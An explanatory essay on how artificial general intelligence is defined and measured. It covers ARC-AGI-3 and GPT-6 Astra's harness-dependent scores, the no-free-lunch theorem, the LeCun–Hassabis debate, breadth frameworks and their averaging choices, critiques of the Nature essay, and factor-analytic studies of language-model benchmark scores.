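ARC Prize replaced static puzzles with games in ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026. The player sees a two-dimensional scene and can act on it, but gets no instructions. They must explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. This partly fills the gap about goals in Chollet's definition, because the player has to discover the goal.

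Efficiency could mean using little data, time or computing power, or taking little risk. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reduces all of these to the number of actions a player needs to solve a game on first seeing it. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

This baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so it is stricter than it sounds. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of the human tests that the average tester would have scored 48% on the published games.

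### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games that ARC Prize doesn't release to the public. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and both scores were records. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back to the game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the record of the game when it gets too long.

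Playing under the Standard harness is like playing a long game while forgetting all your thoughts after each move, except for what you jotted down. OpenAI had noticed this problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and dropped the oldest parts of the game's history once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the model's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. That is OpenAI's own account of its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point the same way:

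| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered much more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Oddly, low effort did worse than none in the Standard harness. TNW adds that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

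The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. The Provider Adapter score is better for finding out what Astra can learn, since nobody would test a person's ability to learn while wiping their memory between moves.

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines. It now says that once a frontier model has worked out how a game behaves, the model usually plays about as efficiently as people.

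ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has reached AGI. The games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of what people learn. More fundamentally, the score counts only the actions taken within each game. In Chollet's formula, the denominator should also include everything relevant that Astra learned in training, which could include a great deal of practice with grids, mazes and puzzle games. The human testers had played games before too, but only within one lifetime. Astra's result is strong evidence that a machine can learn an unfamiliar game from very little play, but it does not establish whether the machine learns as efficiently as a person by Chollet's definition.

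### The no-free-lunch theorem

All these definitions average performance over some collection of tasks, and the choice of tasks matters more than it might seem. David Wolpert showed in 1996 that no learning method is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, with every problem equally likely. The next year, he and William Macready proved a similar result for programs that search for the best solution to a problem. Both results are called no-free-lunch theorems.

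A small example shows why this is true. Suppose a learner has to answer yes or no to each of four pictures. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets of right answers. The learner finds out that the first three answers are yes. Only two of the 16 sets fit, one with yes for the last picture and one with no. If all 16 were equally likely to begin with, the last answer is yes half the time. A learner who expects the pattern to continue therefore does no better than one who expects it to break or one who tosses a coin.

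This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that all problems are equally likely, because almost all possible problems have no pattern. With 20 pictures there are 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, but only 1,023 descriptions are shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one set in 1,000 can have a description that short. Most of the others are close to random lists, which can only be memorised, so nobody could learn anything in a world made up of such problems.

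The theorem's assumption doesn't hold in our world, where dropped objects fall every time and words mean roughly the same thing from one day to the next. Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the problems we meet in our universe are a very special selection. A learner suited to that selection can beat other learners across all of it. Legg and Hutter also drop the assumption, since they give simple environments more weight than complicated ones. So the theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence, though it does mean that every learner relies on assumptions about the problems it will face and will do badly when those assumptions are wrong.

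### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about whether humans have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the concept was "complete BS". He said people think of themselves as general only because the problems they can't imagine never occur to them. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports that he also pointed to tasks that other animals do better than humans.

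Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he said the brain approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any calculation. He argued that a system built this way can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

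LeCun answered with a count. The optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, has about a million fibres. Suppose that each fibre is either on or off, and that a visual task means answering yes or no to each possible pattern, such as whether it contains a cat. With three fibres there would be 2³ = 8 patterns, and 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning a yes or a no to them, so 256 possible tasks. With a million fibres there are:

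2^1,000,000 patterns, and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks

The number of patterns alone has more than 300,000 digits. LeCun then estimated how many different brains are possible. If a brain has 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, and describing each one takes 32 bits, describing the whole brain takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. At most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains are then possible, and each can perform only one version of the task at a time. Those brains could perform only a vanishingly small share of the possible versions, so LeCun called humans "ridiculously specialized".

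The arithmetic is right, and it would hardly matter if his estimate of the brain were a trillion times too low. The argument proves that no human can learn every possible visual task, so human intelligence isn't universal. But Hassabis had not claimed that it was universal in practice, and the same argument applies to anything that could exist. A computer with one bit of memory for every atom in the observable universe would have about 10⁸⁰ bits, and could still perform only a vanishingly small share of the tasks.

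We also can't use the count to judge which minds are more general than others. A device consisting of an eye with three fibres and a memory of eight bits could perform all 256 of its possible tasks. Although the device could never recognise a face, it is perfectly general by LeCun's measure, and a human being is not.

LeCun's count weights every task equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. Nearly all of these tasks label images yes or no without any pattern. The few with a pattern cover almost everything anyone would want to see, so we lose nothing by failing at the rest. LeCun acknowledged that most of these tasks would look completely random to us, and he takes this as a sign of how narrow we are. But most of them have no pattern that a better mind could find.

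Hassabis's argument from Turing machines has a weakness too. If general intelligence meant being able to compute anything in principle, nearly every computer ever sold would have it. A home computer from the 1980s could carry out any calculation, given enough time and memory, but it couldn't learn French or work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, because running a program is much easier than finding the right one. General intelligence depends on how quickly a system learns with the memory and data it actually has, which is closer to Chollet's definition.

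LeCun said that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He has since co-written a paper that proposes dropping the term AGI, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. Both men accept that brains are finite and that evolution shaped them for particular problems. They differ over whether "general" should mean covering every possible problem or a very wide range of the problems that arise in our world. We can say that a human is more general than a chimpanzee only if we use the second meaning.

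LeCun's ordinary examples are better evidence than his count. He said people are poor at chess compared with machines because they can't search through enough moves or hold enough positions in memory. This shows that human depth is limited even in a game that humans invented. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the jumbo jet, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. His evidence is much the same as Yudkowsky's, and neither shows how many capacities are involved.

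## General intelligence defined as breadth of performance

Many definitions of AGI are based on what a system can already do, whereas LeCun and Hassabis were arguing about what minds can learn. Both approaches are about as old as the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could do nearly any work that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg independently suggested the term in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The book's definition included learning to solve new problems.

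Measuring what a system can do is easier than measuring how well it learns, because it doesn't require knowing what the system saw in training. But someone has to choose the tasks, decide what counts as good performance, and combine the results.

### A grid of performance and generality

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which places AI systems on a grid of performance and generality. Generality has only two values. A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, and a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

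| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as 50% of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least as good as 90% | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

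The grid rates depth and breadth separately, so Deep Blue can rank far above ChatGPT in performance without being general. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, also from 2023, made a similar distinction by comparing language models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for almost any calculation. The essay concluded that AI had already achieved generality and would now get better at it.

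A general system reaches a level on the grid if it performs at that level on most tasks, so it can still be poor at some. Morris and colleagues didn't specify the list of tasks, and "most" could mean 51% of them or 90%.

The Competent level is also harder to reach than it sounds, because it is measured against adults who already have the relevant skill. A typical accountant translates worse than the median translator and programs worse than the median programmer. Hardly any individual human would be Competent across a long enough list of tasks. Yet *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that this level is closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI.

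### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To specify these abilities, it takes ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the hierarchy of abilities behind many modern intelligence tests, and gives each a weight of 10%. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

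| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3% | 3% |
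| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's scores were very uneven, a pattern the AI literature calls "jagged". It got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The storage tests include retelling a story after a delay and remembering a user's corrections in later conversations. A language model normally stops learning when its training ends, so companies work around this by saving notes for it to reread.

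The 57% score describes a model from August 2025, so it isn't a measure of current AI. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers still use the framework. For example, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, September 2026) reduces the framework's ten domains to fluid and crystallized intelligence.

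Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores for the broad abilities, which gives a total whether or not the abilities correlate. Although the list of abilities comes from research on human intelligence, this total is not a general factor, which depends on those correlations. In people, a high score in mathematics is a reason to expect good scores elsewhere, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage.

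Equal weights favour breadth, but they also make the total depend on how the domains are divided. Some versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model treat storing and retrieving memories as one broad ability. Merging the storage and retrieval domains would leave nine domains and raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%, with no change in its abilities.

It isn't clear what a real well-educated adult would score. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of a particular pose in Greek sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose abilities that well-educated people often have, but few people have all of them. If 80% of educated adults can answer each question, the average educated adult will score 80%. A blind professor could score at most 90%, so would fall short of general intelligence by this standard.

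Burnell and colleagues similarly complain that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance. Until someone gives the whole battery to a good sample of adults, we can't tell how far GPT-5's 57% was from an actual person's score.

### How the choice of average affects the score

Suppose one system scores 100 in five domains and 20 in the other five, while another scores 60 in all ten. Three common ways of averaging their scores give different results:

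| Average | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 45 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 33 | 60 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Since half the scores are 100 and half are 20, this equals √(100 × 20). The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals, which here is 2 / (1/100 + 1/20).

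The best average depends on how the work uses the skills. Suppose the scores are percentage chances of success. If each task needs only one domain, and all ten domains come up equally often, both systems succeed 60% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean of their scores. If every task instead needs one skill from each half of the list, the uneven system succeeds 100% × 20% = 20% of the time, and the even one 60% × 60% = 36%. The geometric means, 45% and 60%, are the square roots of these success rates.

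The harmonic mean makes sense if the scores are speeds. A system that does 100 tasks a day of one kind and 20 a day of another needs six days to do 100 of each. That is 200 tasks in six days, or about 33 a day, which is the harmonic mean of 100 and 20.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of domain scores, so a gain of 10 points counts the same in any domain, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This treats general intelligence as a collection of separate skills. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also averages across domains, but scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1. A system that scores 0.5 in every domain gets the same average as one that scores 1 in half of them and 0 in the rest.

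Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. He points out that reasoning depends on working memory, for example, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. His measure uses a formula that includes all three averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores in the n domains. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. The uneven system in the example gets about 45, and the even one still gets 60.

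On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point higher than the published table.)

Much of GPT-5's low score comes from its zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, however good the other nine scores are. To keep the calculation from breaking down, Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth of full marks and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. If he had used 1% instead, the mean would have been about 39%.

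Fourati also considers an imaginary model that scores 30% for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, but its score on his measure would more than double, to about 54%. He takes this as evidence that fixing the worst weakness brings the largest benefit. The example also shows how much the measure depends on one domain, and on how close to zero that domain's score is.

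He argues that his figures agree better with scores on difficult reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to his figure of 24% than to the arithmetic mean of 58%, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on another hard test. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests aren't equivalent, and an easier set of puzzles would have agreed with the arithmetic mean.

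The case of the American Henry Molaison shows both the merit and the problem of penalising weaknesses so heavily. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new long-term memories of facts or events. He needed other people to look after him, which supports Fourati's view that one severe weakness can't simply be averaged away. But he had an IQ of 112 two years after the surgery, so a geometric mean close to zero would be a strange description of his intelligence.

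No domain can score above 100%, so all three averages reach 100% only when every domain does. Hendrycks and Fourati therefore agree about what AGI would be, and disagree only about how close systems that fall short of it, such as GPT-5, come.

### Profiles instead of averages

Burnell and colleagues avoid choosing an average by reporting a separate result for each of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions, and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. This breadth definition therefore treats the ability to learn as one of the things a system should be able to do.

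The paper proposes giving AI systems and people the same unpublished tasks, then reporting what percentage of the people each system beats in each faculty. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The profiles in the paper are invented because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were still lacking in March 2026.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the people tested. This is true for each faculty separately, but not for performance across all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If each pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, about one in 11 would be. In that second case, a system that only just beat the median in every faculty would be above the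 median in more faculties than about 90% of people.

They also want to test the whole system, including its tools. They admit that this is like saying someone becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. But a model is hard to separate from the software around it, and people use the two together. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much this choice can matter.

### Generality separate from capability

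A six-year-old can do easy tasks in many subjects but no difficult ones. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to measure this kind of generality separately from capability. They arrange tasks by difficulty and record the share that a system solves at each level. Capability is the area under the resulting curve, and generality depends on how far the successes spread across levels of difficulty.

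Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give a version of the formula:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

generality = 1/S

Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of tasks solved at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks solved. The integral sums over all levels of difficulty. S is the spread, and a smaller spread means greater generality.

Suppose a generalist solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. A specialist knows only half the subjects, but solves every task in them up to difficulty 10. The specialist therefore solves half of all tasks at each level. Their capability is the same, but the specialist has half the generality:

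| | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist: everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Specialist: half of everything up to difficulty 10 | 5 | 6.5 | 0.15 |
| Stronger generalist: everything up to difficulty 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.11 |

In the last row, the stronger generalist has the lowest generality even though it can do everything the other two can, because solving harder tasks increases the spread. This version of the formula gives sensible results only for systems of equal capability.

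The method also needs a scale of difficulty that works across subjects. People find multiplying ten-digit numbers much harder than recognising a friend, but the reverse was true for a computer of the 1980s. A machine could look much less general on a scale based on human difficulty than on one suited to machines. Dhar and colleagues measure difficulty by the resources a task needs, but those also depend on the solver's approach.

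### Which human sets the bar

AGI is often defined as the ability to do almost every cognitive task a human can do. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) point out that "a human" is ambiguous. If it means a top expert in every subject, no human qualifies. Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry but wasn't an expert in number theory, and Albert Einstein couldn't speak Mandarin.

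Their essay in *Nature* says we should ask of a machine only what we ask of one person. That standard requires strong performance in each of a broad range of domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. It doesn't require perfection, a human-like brain or mastery of every subject.

Chen, a philosopher, and his three colleagues at the University of California San Diego also argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines in the same way. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the essay, describes three tiers of evidence:

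| Tier | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert level | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

In a Turing test, a judge holds text conversations and tries to tell the machine from the human. In March 2025 other researchers at the same university reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best language models have passed the first two tiers. They say AGI already exists, since hardly any humans reach the third tier.

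General intelligence shouldn't require expertise in everything. But Curie's lack of expertise in number theory and GPT-5's lack of long-term memory are different kinds of gap. Curie could have studied number theory, whereas GPT-5 couldn't decide to start remembering its conversations. Being unable to learn from experience is a more serious limitation than lacking knowledge one could acquire, even if both have the same effect on a total score.

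Chen and colleagues consider the objection that language models need far more data than children. They reply that someone who takes ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who takes one year. That is true of chess skill, but Chollet would say the faster learner is more intelligent, so their reply works only for someone who already defines intelligence by performance.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* shows that whether current AI counts as AGI depends on the definition. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, J. E. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks against several kinds of definition. The claim passed only when the definition was based on performance, and failed when the definition required a full profile of human abilities or efficient learning. One person did all the scoring,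 but the result isn't surprising, since an AI can outperform an adult on many tasks and still have serious gaps.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the essay, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and answers the essay's title question yes in one sense and no in another. That seems right. Chen and colleagues make a good case that language models have knowledge as broad as any individual's, but not that they have every kind of ability that ordinary people share.

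### Replies to the *Nature* essay

*Nature* published several replies, including one by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who give a longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that high benchmark scores don't establish it. Companies can train models on the benchmarks or on very similar material. Some medical models kept giving correct answers after researchers removed information the models should have needed, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

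This is a serious objection to any definition that counts test results. It is weaker against tests of unfamiliar tasks, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-6 Astra learned those games without instructions, after the reply appeared. The games still don't show whether a model is reliable at ordinary work, where the rules can change and nobody says when the task is over.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but that doesn't mean they understood what a person is. Likewise, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but the models remained confident when the evidence was thin, while people became more cautious.

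We can investigate these examples without looking inside the mind, though. We could find out how much the pigeons understood by giving them different tasks, and researchers discovered that the models were overconfident from the models' answers. The examples are reasons to test more kinds of behaviour before calling a system general.

The reply's economic argument is less convincing. It cites economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Economic effects also depend on how quickly firms adopt a technology and reorganise their work, so a very capable system could still have a small effect. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus, deliberately left economic effects out of their definition.

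Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, says Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat people and language models as equally mysterious. We attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do. We know that language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. To establish AGI, he says, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

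No machine could pass that test, because whatever a machine does results from its mechanism. If neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely, humans would fail it too. Knowing what a model was trained to do is also different from knowing how the model does it. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but that doesn't tell us how people solve equations.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised an old objection to the Turing test when discussing the essay in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A gigantic table that listed a good reply to every possible conversation would behave like an intelligent person, but all the intelligence would belong to whoever wrote it. Maudlin says that what we know about how a system was made should therefore affect what we conclude from its behaviour. For example, a glance is enough to identify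 fruit in a shop, unless we know that someone has been filling the shelves with imitations.

The table would have enormous breadth and no ability to learn, so Maudlin is right that performance alone doesn't prove a particular cause. But nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ sequences of 50 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system has to get its answers some other way, such as by finding patterns that apply to many conversations. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can do this without being bigger than the universe, but his reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

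Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed an inconsistency in the essay. Chen and colleagues start from the tasks that humans can do, but call it human-centred bias when critics include tasks that need a body. They say people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Story agrees that it might be intelligent, but says it wouldn't have general intelligence by their own definition. They could answer him by counting only tasks that don't require movement, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but they would then have to defend that limit.

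### Discoveries like Einstein's

Hassabis proposes a much higher standard. He argues that the human brain is the only general intelligence we know of, so an AGI should be able to do everything human brains have done, including the work of the greatest scientists. As a test, he has suggested training an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

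Nearly everyone alive in 1911, including nearly every physicist, would have failed this test. Chen and colleagues place such breakthroughs in the superhuman tier and consider it unfair to demand them of a machine when we don't demand them of each other.

Hassabis could reply that it may be fairer to compare an AI model with the human species than with an individual, because a company can run many thousands of copies of one model and give each a different problem. And if what matters is the best a kind of brain can do, Einstein's work is evidence about human brains in general.

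Discovering general relativity is a poor test of breadth. A system built only for physics might discover it yet be unable to write a letter or plan a journey. The test is better at detecting originality, which ordinary benchmarks tend to miss because their writers already know the answers.

The result would also be hard to interpret. A system trained on text from before 1911 would have much less to learn from than today's models, so it might fail for lack of data. Einstein also didn't work in isolation. His friend Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the mathematics of curved spaces, and the mathematician David Hilbert reached very similar equations in the same month in 1915. A fairer test would use many discoveries from different fields and give people without Einstein's record the same information and time.

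### Generality without intelligence

Dhar and colleagues think researchers should measure how general AI systems are instead of asking whether they are intelligent. They distinguish three assumptions behind most tests of AI. They accept generality, the assumption that a system should do well on many tasks. They reject stability, the assumption that some fixed set of tasks can represent all tasks, and realism, the assumption that one underlying property, intelligence, produces the good performance.

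To show that the first doesn't depend on the others, they imagine three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three sports, and it learns them all. Another assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and ends up with a robot that can't play polo. The third tries to give a robot a single quality of "athletic intelligence", but fails because the sports make conflicting demands.

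Dhar and colleagues decide how each robot turns out, so the story can't show which approach would work in practice. It does show that an engineer can aim for breadth without assuming a single capacity, and that a tester can measure breadth just by recording how well the robot plays each sport.

One definition of generality is average performance over an environment, meaning a range of tasks with a probability for each. Testers can add new tasks as people find new uses for AI, but someone has to choose the probabilities. If handball tasks are given 90% of the probability, a handball specialist will look very general. Legg and Hutter faced the same difficulty when choosing weights for their environments.

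Dhar and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for testing on many tasks. If a tester draws tasks at random from the environment, uncertainty about performance on further tasks shrinks roughly with the square root of the number tested, so 100 tasks give about ten times the precision of one. This holds only if the later tasks come from the same environment, so a robot's results in a hundred handball matches are little help in predicting how well it will play polo.

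Their argument against realism is weaker. They say that learning many tasks together works because the system finds structure the tasks share. But if one piece of shared structure helps with every task, it is close to what other researchers mean by a single capacity. The robot that learned all three sports presumably got better at tracking a moving ball, which would help it in each.

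## Whether AI systems have a general factor

To test whether AI systems that score well on one task also tend to score well on others, researchers repeat Spearman's procedure with AI models in place of schoolboys and benchmarks in place of school subjects. The totals that Hendrycks and colleagues calculate can't show this.

AI models are a more unusual sample than the schoolboys Spearman studied. Many models are near-copies of others, because anyone can download a published model, train it a little further and release it under a new name. Companies also design each new model to beat earlier ones on benchmarks they already know about.

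If AGI is the variance that AI systems' scores share, as Gignac and Szodorai propose, it belongs to a group of systems, and no single system can have it. A group of very weak models could show as much of it as a group of very strong ones. Most people mean something very different by AGI, but whether the scores share variance is still worth knowing.

### The study of 591 models

The most cited study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), took the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Removing near-copies and models that had since disappeared left 591. The 12 tests included arithmetic word problems, European history, medical knowledge and choosing the most likely continuation of a short scene.

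All 66 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73. The average for people on mental tests is usually 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40–50% for people. But one factor alone didn't reproduce the correlations well, so Ilić and Gignac added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests.

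Better measurement explains part of the difference between the models and people. The models didn't get tired, half the tests had about 300 questions or more, and the typical reliability was 0.97. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of the parts of a human IQ test at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for measurement error raises the average correlation between tests from about 0.47 to 0.60 (0.47 / 0.78) for people and from 0.73 to 0.75 for the models, which narrows the gap by a little under half.

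The tests were also rather alike. They all used text, and three of them, on ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous facts, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them practically one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the factor, but point out that the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

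They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Szodorai conclude that the evidence favours achievement and expertise, because AI systems usually train on material like the tests. The correlations can't settle this, because English schoolchildren's examination results also have a strong general factor, and examinations measure achievement. The tasks would show intelligence in Gignac and Szodorai's sense only if they were new to the models, and the correlations don't show whether they were.

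### Later studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in the early study *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed only 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

More recent studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used newer scores from the same company, and Krakauer collected scores that companies and independent testers had published.

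*AGC-Bench* (2026) similarly reports one factor across six creative domains, including storytelling. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for scores on a letter-analogy test, so they concluded that it isn't just fluid reasoning. But one analogy test is a limited measure of general ability, and controlling for it leaves most of what makes one model better than another.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance | Average correlation |
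|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 0.73 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | about 0.75 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains | 81.5% | about 0.78 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 0.79 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | about 0.88 |
| *People, typical test batteries* | – | – | 40–50% | 0.45–0.50 |

The shares are not directly comparable, because the top two rows report a factor and the next three report a first component, which always gives a larger share for the same data. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a first component would have captured about 75% of the variance. The average correlations are easier to compare, and four of them are either reported or follow closely from the shares. In every study of models, the average correlation is well above the human range.

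The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. A lenient rule keeps every factor that captures more variance than one average test. Zhu mentions a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors using this rule and a second criterion. A stricter rule keeps only factors larger than those that random scores would usually produce. Both rules kept one factor in Zhu's data.

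Zhu also tried a more practical test: hiding one benchmark and predicting its scores from the others. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a model's average on the rest predicted 77% of the variance, and using three factors raised this to 81%. Three factors also did better on most of the other benchmarks, but they did worse with a different family of prediction methods. One number therefore captures most of the differences between models on these benchmarks, though probably not quite all.

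### Release date

Newer AI models tend to be better at everything, as older children are. Spearman adjusted schoolboys' class rankings for age because, in a group of mixed ages, performance in almost any two school subjects would correlate. Researchers who compare AI models need to make a similar adjustment.

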